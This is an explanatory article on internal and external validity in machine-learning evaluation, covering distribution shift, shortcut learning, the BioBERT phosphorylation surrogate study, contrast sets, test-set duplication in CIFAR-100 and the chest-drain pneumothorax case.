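# Internal and external validity in AI evaluation, and where out-of-distribution failure belongs

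## What internal validity, external validity and distribution shift mean

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by its score on a test set, a batch of cases with known answers that they kept out of training. A model can do well on that batch and then do badly on cases from another hospital, another year or another group of users. Researchers have documented this many times and agree that it matters, but they disagree about what kind of failure it is. Some think the original study was sound but its result did not generalize, while others think the good score never meant what people took it to mean. Both camps use the terms internal validity and external validity, which come from experimental science, but not everyone uses them in the same way.

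### Campbell's distinction

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the terms "internal validity" and "external validity" in 1957. Internal validity concerned whether the experimental stimulus made a real difference in the one instance studied. For external validity, the question was "to what populations, settings, and variables can this effect be generalized?", as quoted by Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*. In 1963 Campbell and Stanley applied both ideas to research on teaching in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. They called internal validity the "basic minimum" because nobody can interpret an experiment without it. They likened the question of external validity to the problem of induction, which no experiment fully settles.

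A made-up trial shows the difference. A company wants to know whether an AI coding assistant helps its programmers. It gives 200 of them the same tasks, randomly assigning half to use the assistant and half to work without it. The group with the assistant finishes 20% sooner.

Internal validity concerns the claim that the assistant made these programmers faster on these tasks. Random assignment supports that claim because any initial difference between the two groups is then due to chance. Threats can still arise after assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several that are specific to such trials: members of the control group may secretly use a chatbot, the developer may update the model midway through, and participants may ignore the instructions on when to use the assistant.

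External validity concerns whether that result supports a broader claim, such as that the assistant makes programmers faster in general. The 200 programmers may all be experienced, the tasks may take an hour when real projects take months, and the next version of the assistant may behave differently. These possibilities cast doubt on the broader claim but not on the 20% result.

Campbell and Stanley gave eight classes of threat to internal validity and four to external validity. The internal threats are other possible causes of the result, such as an event between the two measurements, participants growing tired, or scorers changing their standards. In the external threats, the treatment does work, but partly because of something peculiar to the study, such as a pretest that put the participants on the alert. So in the original sense, a result that fails only on external validity still reflects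 a real effect. The two aims also conflict. The company could strengthen internal validity by freezing the model version and watching everyone in a quiet room, but the trial would then be less like ordinary work.

According to Shadish and colleagues, Campbell later recalled that he wanted a second term, "external validity", because enthusiasm for randomized experiments in the 1950s had given students the impression that randomization dealt with every threat to validity. The new term named the threats that randomization did not address.

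### The list of four

Cook and Campbell expanded internal and external validity into four types in 1979, and Shadish and colleagues revised the definitions in 2002. The four types apply to the trial of the coding assistant as follows.

| Type | What the inference is about | In the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion validity | Whether treatment and outcome vary together, and how strongly | Could two groups of 100 differ by 20% through chance alone? |
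| Internal validity | Whether the treatment caused that covariation | Did the assistant produce the difference, or did something else? |
| Construct validity | Which general concepts the people, settings, treatments and measures stand for | Does finishing sooner amount to "productivity"? |
| External validity | Whether the causal relation holds for other people, settings, treatments and measures | Would novices gain as much? Would a newer model help as much? |

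Construct validity is easy to confuse with external validity because both involve inferences beyond the particulars of the study. Construct validity concerns the inference from a measure to the concept it is supposed to represent, while external validity concerns the inference from one set of cases to another. AI evaluation relies heavily on construct validity, since benchmarks tend to be named after an ability ("reasoning", "coding") but measure answers to particular questions. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the example of an assistant that raises people's scores through superficial fluency or sheer length, without improving the skill the score was meant to capture.

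Shadish and colleagues treat all four types of validity as properties of inferences, never of designs or methods. Some critics of how the terms are used in AI base their whole argument on this point.

### What a held-out test estimates

Developers usually test a machine-learning model by collecting cases, each with an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$, and dividing them at random into two parts. They fit a model $f$ to one part and score it on the other, the held-out test set. This test has no treatment or control group. Stanford AI Lab gives the random split as the standard example of the field's most common assumption, that training and test data are "independently and identically distributed", or i.i.d.

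The score on $n$ test cases is the empirical error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss, a number for how wrong an answer is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\hat{R}$ is just the share of wrong answers. What the developer wants to know is the expected error over the whole distribution $P$ from which the cases come, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines as the average loss over all the pairs that $P$ could produce:

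$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

$\hat{R}$ is an unbiased estimate of $R_P$, meaning that it is right on average, if two conditions hold. First, the test data must be independent of the model. This fails if a developer tries fifty models on one test set and reports the best, because the best score is partly due to luck with those particular cases. It also fails if the model's training data contained some of the test answers. Second, the test cases must be independent draws from $P$, which a thousand frames from a single video are not.

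The last condition is that the test set has enough cases. When error is measured as the share of wrong answers, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{R_P(1-R_P)/n}$. If the true error is 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 cases and about 0.8 with 10,000.

All of this concerns $P$. The random split ensures that training and test cases come from the same source, but it doesn't protect against a change of source, much as random assignment in the 1950s didn't protect against an unrepresentative pool of subjects.

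### Distribution shift

Suppose the developer now puts the model to work on cases from another distribution, $Q$. Zhao writes the new expected error as the old one plus a remainder:

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

The equation is true by definition, since $\Delta$ is the loss (or, occasionally, gain) in performance from the change of distribution. It is still useful because it shows that a million more test cases from $P$ would give a precise estimate of the first term but no information about the second.

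Sometimes no one can control that second term, as Zhao shows with a short proof. Suppose some inputs occur under $Q$ but never under $P$, and imagine two versions of the new problem that differ only in giving those inputs opposite answers. Data from $P$ look the same in both versions, so a training procedure that uses only those data returns the same model either way. That model is wrong on each of those inputs in one version or the other. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, states that the problem has no solution without assumptions about the task.

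A difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift, and cases from $Q$ are out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model that learned from $P$. In Arjovsky's example, a program learns to translate by training on a large collection of United Nations documents. Unlike new UN documents, requests from ordinary users are OOD, even if they differ from the training documents only in word frequencies or sentence length. "OOD" therefore covers anything from a slight change of style to completely different inputs.

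Researchers sort shifts by what changes and what stays put.

- In covariate shift the mix of inputs $P(X)$ changes, while the relation $P(Y \mid X)$ between input and answer stays the same. The translator meets more slang, but what counts as a correct translation of a given sentence has not changed.
- In label shift the mix of answers $P(Y)$ changes, while $P(X \mid Y)$, the way each class looks, stays the same. Flu becomes more common in winter, with the same symptoms as before.
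- In concept shift $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes, so that the same input calls for a different answer. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, describe a possible case in the mapping of poverty from satellite images: metal roofs go with wealthier households in Kenya and Uganda, and in other countries they may go with poorer ones.

The categories are less distinct than the list suggests, because a change in the mix of labels can also change the best prediction from the same input. Suppose a sign appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If 1 patient in 100 has the disease, a patient with the sign has about an 8% chance of having it. If 10 in 100 have the disease, that chance rises to 50%. Zhao warns that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is.

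### A measured shift: satellite images

WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, collects ten datasets in which a realistic distribution shift noticeably lowers model performance. In one, the task is to sort satellite images from five regions of the world into 62 categories of building or land use. The researchers trained a standard image classifier on 76,863 images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 and after. Averaged over three training runs, its accuracy was 55.7% on images from the Americas and 32.3% on images from Africa.

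Africa became the weak spot only when the time period changed as well. On held-out images from before 2013, the same models were more accurate on Africa (69.1%) than on the Americas (61.4%). The results also do not fit the explanation that the models had too few African images to learn from. There were far fewer training images from Africa than from the Americas, but Oceania supplied even fewer and had the highest accuracy of the five regions on the later test, 59.1%.

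Koh and colleagues suspect that label shift is part of the reason, because the African images contain many more single residential units and far fewer recreational facilities than the others. Label shift can hardly be the full explanation, since the models did well on the earlier African images. The researchers also suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period than other regions. They checked whether a new satellite sensor that came into use in 2014 played a role, but found that accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp break.

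It is also difficult to tell the effect of a shift from the effect of harder questions. Koh and colleagues give the example of counting heads of wheat, which is harder where the crop grows densely. A model trained on sparse fields will do worse on dense ones, but a model trained on dense fields might too. Comparing scores on old and new data mixes the two effects, so they hold the test images fixed and vary the training data. For the satellite images, they trained a second set of models on the same number of images, half of them from the later period. Accuracy on the worst region of the later test rose from 32.3% to 48.6%. They can attribute this 16.3-point gap to the shift, whereas comparing the old test with the new one had given a gap of 26 points.

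*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that Africa was generally the worst region in its experiments on these images too. Continents are a crude unit, though, and *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the same collection by country because conditions vary so much within each continent. The ten datasets don't show how often shifts hurt performance, because Koh and colleagues chose them for their large drops. They set aside others, including some on autonomous driving, where they saw no substantial drop or traced the differences to something other than the shift.

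### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Some failures under shift happen because a model relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the answer that holds in the collected data but is not part of the task. A decision rule that relies on such a correlation is called a shortcut. Shadish and colleagues open their chapter with the example of Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to subtle signs of when the people around him expected the tapping to start and stop.

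Zhao offers a toy model in which each input has a core feature and a spurious one. The sign of the core feature gives the correct answer everywhere. The spurious feature matches the answer with probability $p$, which varies from place to place. If $p$ is 0.95 where the developers collect their data, a model that reads only the spurious feature will get about 95% right both in training and on the held-out test, because the random split puts the same correlation in both sets. Training may well produce such a model if the spurious feature is easier to learn. Where $p$ is 0.10, that model gets 10% right, whereas a model that had learned the core feature would be as accurate as before.

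The toy model also shows that the same shift can be classified differently depending on which features are considered. Given the whole input, the correct answer never changes, so this is covariate shift. But the relation between the spurious feature and the correct answer has reversed, so for a model that uses only that feature, the change looks like concept shift.

Real data seldom separate so cleanly. In another WILDS dataset, models must label online comments as toxic or harmless, and earlier work had shown that such models can associate toxicity with the mere mention of certain groups of people. The standard model labeled 92.2% of comments correctly overall. Koh and colleagues then split the same test set by the group a comment mentions and by whether the comment was toxic, and accuracy on the worst slice was 56.0%. A shortcut based on group mentions may not explain the whole gap. Toxic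 comments are rare, and giving the two classes equal weight in training raised accuracy on the worst slice to 69.2%. Koh and colleagues add that comments about some groups may be harder to label, with more disagreement among the human raters.

### Which claim has failed

After the satellite model's first test, someone might have made the modest claim that it labels about 60% of images correctly for the mixture of places and years that the data came from. The later results for Africa don't contradict that claim. A bolder claim, that the model will do about as well on images from 2016 onwards in every region, is false. Someone might also have explained the score by saying that the model had learned to recognize land use. Whether the drop in Africa counts against this explanation depends on why accuracy dropped, which the accuracy figures alone don't show.

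Campbell's definitions also don't settle whether out-of-distribution (OOD) failure is a failure of internal or external validity. He defines internal validity as a matter of whether a treatment made a difference, and a held-out test has no treatment. To apply the term to a model, researchers first have to decide what takes the treatment's place, and AI researchers have chosen different things. Classifying an OOD failure therefore requires identifying which claim failed, and whether that claim was about the study itself or about how far its results generalize.

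## The view that shortcuts are internal failures and distribution shift is external

Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) apply ideas from medical trials to model testing in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) They treat the model's grasp of language as the cause, in place of a medical treatment, and its score as the effect. A score is internally valid if the model reached it through the linguistic abilities that the task calls for, and externally valid if it carries over to the whole population of texts that the task covers.

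On this view, a shortcut is a failure of internal validity, while failure on out-of-distribution text generally counts as a failure of external validity. Elangovan and colleagues also say that researchers should examine external validity only once they have established internal validity.

### "Out-of-distribution" as an overused explanation

When a language model does badly outside its official test set, researchers usually blame out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Elangovan and colleagues think they do this too readily. A distribution describes how often each value of a variable occurs, but researchers haven't agreed on which variables matter for text. These could be words, sentence lengths, topics or writing styles. There is also no agreed formal definition of OOD text or method for detecting it, so almost any text can count as OOD after a model has failed on it.

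Clinical researchers define the population in advance. A drug trial usually concerns everyone with a certain disease, perhaps within one country or insurance scheme, and the researchers draw their sample from those people. NLP benchmarks seldom have a defined population. GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests, is not drawn from any clearly defined population of texts. This matters a great deal if a developer promises at least 70% accuracy in real use, but not if the claim is only that one model beats another on GLUE.

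Even for a task that sounds specific, such as "reviews on the film site IMDb", the developer may still have to specify the language, the style and how far the domain extends. So although Elangovan and colleagues treat OOD problems as external, they accept "it was OOD" as an explanation only from someone who has first defined the population or distribution.

### The email signature and the new word

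Their example of an internal failure is a made-up project on customer emails. Researchers collect 500 emails each from organizations A and B, and train models to tell positive emails from negative ones. Organization A gives better service, and its emails happen to contain the marker "FROM-ORG-A". A deep-learning model gets over 90% right, while a simpler model that relies on words such as "great" and "mediocre" gets 75%. The code works and the difference is statistically significant, but the deep-learning model relies mainly on the marker.

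If nine in ten of A's emails are positive and nine in ten of B's are negative, the signature alone gives 90% accuracy. As in Zhao's toy model, a held-out test can't reveal the problem. The failure counts as internal because the conclusion that the deep model is better at judging sentiment is already wrong for these thousand emails, before anyone tries the model on a third organization.

The external example is a model that links words such as "good" with positive sentiment. Elangovan and colleagues say this model may be internally valid, because that link is a real part of the task. It may still do poorly on the wider population when people use newer terms such as "heartwarming", because the training sample did not represent that population well enough.

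The two failures need different repairs. The first model's developers should delete the signature or collect more complaints from A and more praise from B, because more emails of the same kind would not help. The second model's developers need a broader sample of reviews. Elangovan and colleagues give this difference as their practical reason for separating internal from external factors, and they add that developers have far more control over the internal ones.

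They put internal validity first because a result with an unknown cause gives no guide to where it will hold. To carry a result to new cases, a researcher has to separate the facts that produced it from the facts that don't matter, and a model that depends on a signature has learned the wrong facts from the start. Campbell and Stanley expressed a similar priority in 1963 when they called internal validity the "basic minimum". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* keeps a version of it for trials of AI tools, stating that external validity gives no support for a causal claim without internal validity. Critics of the scheme question whether the order applies to models at all.

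The boundary between internal and external failures is less clear than the examples make it look. Elangovan and colleagues distinguish true understanding, reasonable heuristics and spurious correlations. Linking "good" with praise is a heuristic that often works but can fail on "not good" or on sarcasm. They do not state whether a failure on "not good" would be internal or external. The model lacks a linguistic ability that the task plainly needs, which suggests an internal failure, yet they were willing to call the "good" model internally valid. Classifying such a failure requires first deciding which patterns belong to the task.

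### The protein study

The paper's main evidence comes from biology. Many proteins change their activity when another protein attaches a phosphate group to them, a process called phosphorylation. The model takes a journal abstract with two proteins marked and predicts whether the abstract describes phosphorylation between them.

Elangovan and colleagues took BioBERT, a language model already trained on a large collection of biomedical abstracts, and trained it further on 139 positive and 1,116 negative examples. The test set had 44 positives and 308 negatives. BioBERT marked 24 of these cases as positive, 15 correctly and 9 incorrectly, which is a precision of 62.5%.

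To find out what BioBERT relied on, they fitted much simpler "surrogate" models. One used only counts of common words. The other was a small decision tree, at most four levels deep, which combined the word-count model's answer with measurements of the text:

- the share of words that name each of the two proteins
- the length of the shortest stretch containing both proteins and a particular trigger word, such as "binds"
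- the same length for any trigger word
- the share of sentences that mention both proteins.

A surrogate of this kind can detect that two names appear close together near a telling word, but it can't determine what the sentence says about them.

They fitted the surrogates to the correct labels and, separately, to BioBERT's predictions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

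$P_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Correcting for chance matters here because BioBERT answered "no" to 328 of the 352 test cases. A surrogate that always answered "no" would match it 93% of the time and still have a kappa of 0.

They ran the same analysis on ChemProt, a dataset of relations between chemicals and proteins, and on SNLI, where a model judges how one sentence relates to another. For the two biology tasks, they also collected predictions on new abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Each cell below gives the kappa for the word-count surrogate, then for the tree.

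| What the surrogate had to match | Phosphorylation | ChemProt | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, training set | 0.33 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Correct labels, test set | 0.26 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.29 / 0.33 |
| Model's predictions, test set | 0.25 / 0.73 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.32 / 0.34 |
| Model's predictions, new abstracts | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.44 / 0.44 | not tested |

In the phosphorylation data, the tree matched the correct labels moderately well in both the training and test sets, so the surface patterns were present in both. On the test set, it matched BioBERT's predictions better than it matched the correct labels (0.73 against 0.55), and its agreement with BioBERT rose to 0.85 on new abstracts. Elangovan and colleagues argue from Occam's razor that if a few surface patterns closely reproduce a model's behavior, there is no evidence that the model has learned more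 than those patterns.

They connect this with an earlier check on real articles. *Large-scale protein-protein post-translational modification extraction* (Elangovan, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied an ensemble of ten BioBERT models to 18 million PubMed abstracts. Reviewers read 30 of the confident phosphorylation predictions and found 6 correct, or 20%. The later paper suggests that reliance on surface patterns may explain the fall from 62.5% to 20%.

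### Other explanations for the protein result

The gap between 0.55 and 0.73 is weaker evidence than it seems. Elangovan and colleagues chose the tree's measurements after studying BioBERT's predictions on this task, which made the tree more likely to match them. They also appear to have scored surrogates on the same cases they fitted them to, since the SNLI tree in the published version (Elangovan et al., 2024) starts from all 9,824 test items. A tree fitted to a set with only 24 positive predictions can match some of them by chance.

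Errors in the labels would produce a similar gap. The labels came from a database of protein interactions, not from people reading each abstract for the purpose. Elangovan and colleagues discovered in 2022 that three test predictions marked as errors were in fact right. A simple rule will usually find it harder to match labels with random mistakes in them than to match a model's consistent output, whatever the model has learned. (Counting those three as correct would raise BioBERT's test precision to 75%.)

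The 0.85 on new abstracts needs even more caution, because that set contained only predictions drawn from the most confident quarter for each class. This selection was meant to exclude OOD cases, since earlier research had found that models tend to be less confident about them. But it also removed the borderline cases, where a crude surrogate would be most likely to differ from BioBERT. Word counts alone reached 0.77 on the new abstracts, up from 0.25 on the test set, so the distance measurements central to the argument added only 0.08.

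The published table also gives both figures a standard error of 0.3 over ten runs. That would imply a standard deviation of about 0.95, which is impossible for values between −1 and 1 that average 0.77 or 0.85. The 0.3 is probably a misprint, and the true uncertainty is unknown.

The other two datasets did not reproduce the pattern, so the evidence for the strong claim comes from one relation in one small dataset. On ChemProt the tree barely outperformed word counts, and on SNLI no surrogate got above 0.34. Elangovan and colleagues point out that those models may still use shortcuts, because a large model can pick up thousands of weak patterns that a small tree would miss. Earlier researchers had found shortcuts in SNLI: words such as "sleeping" and "cat" almost never appear in its examples of entailment, where one sentence follows from the other. The method can therefore provide evidence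 that a model uses shortcuts, but not that it avoids them.

The samples are small, but the fall in precision from 62.5% to 20% is too large to be chance, since the 95% ranges (roughly 43–79% and 10–37%) don't overlap. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the 30 predictions behind the 20% had passed a strict filter for high confidence and low disagreement within the ensemble. All nine test predictions that passed the same filter were correct on inspection, so a matched comparison gives a steeper fall, from nine out of nine to six out of 30.

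Part of that fall may come from how rare the relation is. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a labeler's precision falls as positives become rarer, even if the labeler's skill stays the same. For the same reason, the disease sign is weaker evidence of the disease where the disease is rare.

The phosphorylation test set was 12.5% positive. In the large run, BioBERT classified every possible pair of proteins in each abstract, and the true share of positives was unknown. On the test set it caught 34% of positives (15 of 44) and wrongly flagged 2.9% of negatives (9 of 308). At those rates, precision would drop to 20% if positives made up about 2% of cases. A change in the share of positives could therefore have a large effect without a shortcut, and that would be an external failure in the paper's own scheme. The calculation ignores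 the confidence filter, so it can't show that rarity caused the drop in the large run.

The reviewers' notes give the shortcut explanation some support. Of the 24 wrong predictions, 19 came from abstracts that did not describe the relation. One of these abstracts reported phosphorylation of the protein FLT3 and mentioned cells that depend on the protein IL3, but it did not describe phosphorylation between the two. A model that responds to the right words and names without working out which protein acts on which would make this mistake. Three more errors came from an earlier step, in which separate software misidentified the proteins, and the last two came from abstracts that never mentioned phosphorylation. Elangovan and colleagues also found in 2022 that the abstracts with confident predictions had vocabulary similar to that of the training abstracts, which makes unfamiliar wording a less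 likely cause.

None of this isolates the cause, and Elangovan and colleagues concede that doing so would take further tests, which are hard to design. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for research into the inner workings of language models. They argue that observation establishes an association, but a claim about what changes a model's behavior needs an intervention. For BioBERT, a researcher could rewrite abstracts so that the two proteins are farther apart while the stated relation stays the same. If the predictions changed, distance would be part of the reason.

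### Scoring answers in pairs

Elangovan and colleagues propose a similar test for general use. In some clinical studies, researchers match each treated patient with a similar untreated one, so that other differences between the groups matter less. The NLP version pairs each test item with a slightly edited copy, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. They illustrate this with three pairs.

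| Original | Edited copy | Credit for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| "The movie is good." (wrong) | "The movie is bad." (right) | 0 |
| "The flower is pretty." (right) | "The flowers are pretty." (wrong) | 0 |
| "Tom did a great job." (right) | "Jack did a great job." (right) | 1 |

Item by item, the model gets four of six right, or 66.7%. By pairs it gets one of three, or 33.3%.

The email model shows that an edit exposes a shortcut when it changes the correct answer but leaves the misleading clue in place. Suppose someone edits each email to reverse its sentiment but keeps the signature. A model that uses only the signature gives the same answer to both versions, so it is always right on one and wrong on the other. Its accuracy falls from 90% on the original emails to 10% on the edited ones, and its pair score is zero. Swapping Tom for Jack would not expose this model's shortcut.

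The idea comes from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set $C(x)$ is a group of inputs very similar to a test item $x$, usually with different correct answers. In one, the question "Should uniforms be worn at school" becomes "Should uniforms be banned at school", and an argument that had counted against the claim now counts for it. A model $f$ is consistent on the set only if it gets everything right:

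$$f(x') = y' \quad \text{for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did worse on the edited items in all of them. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it got 39% of the sets entirely right. To check whether the edited items were harder, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, leaving out whoever had written the edits. Their own scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

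Scoring by pairs lowers results even for a model without shortcuts, because the model must get both items right. If its errors are independent, a model that gets 66.7% of items right will get about 44% of pairs right. The score expected from independent errors is therefore a useful baseline for the pair score.

Gardner and colleagues' film review model got 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited copies right. If its errors on the two sets were unrelated, it would get both reviews right in 79% of pairs. It did so in 77.8%, so the paired score adds little to the two separate scores. Gardner and colleagues also tested a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, on deciding which word a phrase belongs to, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". The parser got 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences right. Unrelated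 errors would put both right in about 30% of pairs, but the parser got both right in only 17.3%. They concluded that it favored one attachment and almost never changed its choice when the phrase changed.

*SILICA* (2026), a benchmark in which models must learn from examples of an unseen language, makes this comparison. It pairs questions about the same situation, one that the model should answer and one on which it should abstain. One system chose correctly on both questions in 51.8% of pairs, compared with the 51.2% expected if it had responded to each question independently at its own rates.

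Edits that leave the correct answer unchanged test for a different fault, sensitivity to irrelevant details. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that when multiple-choice questions were reworded, models gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of them, averaged over the models tested. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes edits closer to Gardner's, such as changing a physics problem so that a different option becomes correct.

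A good pair score doesn't prove that a model understands the task. Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm success, because nobody can write every relevant variation. The clinical analogy is also inexact. In a trial, researchers change or compare the treatment, which here would be the model's linguistic ability. A paired test changes the text instead. It shows which features of the input affect the answer, but concluding that linguistic ability caused the score still requires an inference.

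Paired tests also make it harder to separate internal from external validity. Elangovan and colleagues use them to establish internal validity within the test set. But Gardner and colleagues designed their edits to fill gaps in the collected data, and angry emails with organization A's signature are such a gap, since they were rare among the thousand emails. Relative to those emails, the edited copies are a small distribution shift. They are ordinary cases only if the population is customer email in general, so even the internal test requires defining the population first.

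### Later uses and rival sortings

*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) applies "internal validity" in much the same sense to benchmarks for large language models. A benchmark has it if it is free of confounding factors, so that the ability it tests explains the scores. The researchers trained simple classifiers on single words, word pairs and measures of readability from 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. The classifiers predicted the correct answers with a kappa above 0.2 on nine benchmarks, and above 0.6 on two of those, about spatial reasoning and corporate lobbying.

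That shows that shortcuts are available, but not that models use them. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compared the accuracy of 44 language models on questions the classifiers got right and questions the classifiers got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better where the classifiers had succeeded. The evidence was moderate, with adjusted p-values between 0.05 and 0.1, and the researchers call it inconclusive. The questions the classifiers got right might just have been easier.

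The 2026 paper by Elangovan and colleagues extends the concern to the answer key. The 2023 study assumed the labels were good, but acknowledged that bad ones could also undermine internal validity. The new paper compares AI models with three radiologists on chest X-rays, using the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer. One task was to spot medical devices such as tubes. On images where the five agreed, the radiologists being tested had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 22 points lower. Where the five split three to two, the radiologists' score dropped to 0.72 and the models averaged about 0.76. Pooling all the images can therefore make a weak model appear as good as an expert. This is another case where a score is wrongly explained, and it can happen without a shortcut in the model or a new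 patient population.

Other researchers classify these failures differently. *Making Intelligence* (2022) also places testing on a different distribution under external validity, but within one type of it, ecological validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research with language models, treats a result that disappears with another model or prompt as an external failure. It treats an output that reflects surface-level language instead of the capacity under study as a problem of construct validity. The internal threats it describes, such as an unannounced model update partway through a study, are closer to Campbell's. *The worst of both worlds* (2022) departs further from Elangovan and colleagues' scheme by discussing shortcut learning itself under external validity.

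## The view that every failure beyond one benchmark is external

For Elangovan and colleagues, a score can be accurate and still lack internal validity, because the model may have reached it through a shortcut. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, instead count a fault as internal only if it spoils the measurement on a single benchmark. If the measurement is sound but the result doesn't carry over to other data or to the real problem, the failure is external. Under this definition, relying on shortcuts is an external failure, like distribution shift.

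The scheme comes from a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation in fields such as computer vision, language processing and recommender systems. Across these fields, researchers announced that new methods beat old ones, but the improvements later disappeared under scrutiny or applied more narrowly than the researchers had hoped.

### Learning problems and tasks

Liao and colleagues define a learning problem as consisting only of one dataset and one metric. An example is ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs, paired with top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's single best guess is right.

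A task is an abstract problem such as "classify images". It has no single true definition, and it can be broad or narrow. For example, telling dogs from cats is part of classifying animals, which is part of classifying images. Several learning problems can represent the same task, as ImageNet and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) both do for image classification. A benchmark is a learning problem that researchers treat as a sign of progress on some task.

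Internal validity concerns what happens within one learning problem. Liao and colleagues write that without it, "the experimental measurement itself is invalid". External validity concerns how a learning problem relates to the task it stands for and to other learning problems.

The papers they have in mind mostly claim that a new algorithm improves on earlier ones. In effect, the algorithm is like the treatment in a medical trial, and the improvement in score is the outcome. For Elangovan and colleagues, the treatment is instead the model's grasp of language, and this difference explains much of the disagreement between the two schemes.

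### Faults inside one benchmark

Weak baselines are a common problem with internal validity. Researchers tune their own method carefully but put much less effort into tuning the older method they compare it with. In two re-evaluations of recommender systems, well-tuned matrix factorization, an older technique, outperformed every newer method it was compared with.

Differences in implementation can also produce false improvements. Of three published versions of the reinforcement-learning algorithm TRPO, the best averaged a reward of nearly 2,000 on a simulated running task, while another averaged 500. In machine translation, unreported choices in computing the BLEU score can shift it by up to 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one leaderboard were 0.14 points apart.

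Reusing a test set can also inflate scores, but Liao and colleagues report that studies found little or no sign of this on ImageNet, several other popular benchmarks and more than 100 Kaggle competitions.

Overlap between test and training data is the clearest measured example of an internal fault. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 100 classes. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found 891 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 104 duplicates within the test set, which together make up the commonly quoted 10%. Most were the same photograph with a change of color, position or scale.

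Barz and Denzler found that one model, ResNet-110, got 26.1% of the whole test set wrong but only 2.9% of the test images that had a duplicate in the training set. They replaced the duplicates with new images from the original source and retested six models. Error rates rose by an average of 2.73 percentage points, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Liao and colleagues describe this as a relative drop in performance of up to 14%, which makes the change sound larger than it is because the 14% is a relative increase in error. The best model's error rose from 17.05% to 19.38%, so its accuracy fell only from about 83% to 81%.

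Even these figures may slightly overstate the effect of memorization. ResNet-110's published error rates imply that it misclassified about 28% of the non-duplicated images and about 38% of the replacements, so the replacements seem to be harder, although Barz and Denzler took care to avoid a distribution shift. If the replacements had been as easy as the non-duplicated images, this model's error would have risen by about 2.3 points instead of 3.2.

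### The chest drains

Liao and colleagues illustrate external validity with a medical example. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines an image classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, among other tasks. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in images without a chest drain.

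A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so it appears in an image only after someone has made the diagnosis. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had one. The radiologist labeled the test images for drains, and the researchers then measured performance separately for collapsed lungs with and without them. They used the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

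| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The model was worst on the patients who most needed it. Untreated collapsed lungs can kill, while treated ones are usually benign.

The evidence only partly supports the common retelling that the model detected drains instead of collapsed lungs. An AUC of 0.77 without drains is well above guessing, so the model had also learned something besides drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be better for images with drains, which could account for part of the gap.

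The three figures are also hard to reconcile. If the researchers compared both groups with the same negative images, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the two, about 0.91. If they compared images with drains only to other images with drains, the drain can't be the clue behind the 0.94. They don't specify which comparison they made.

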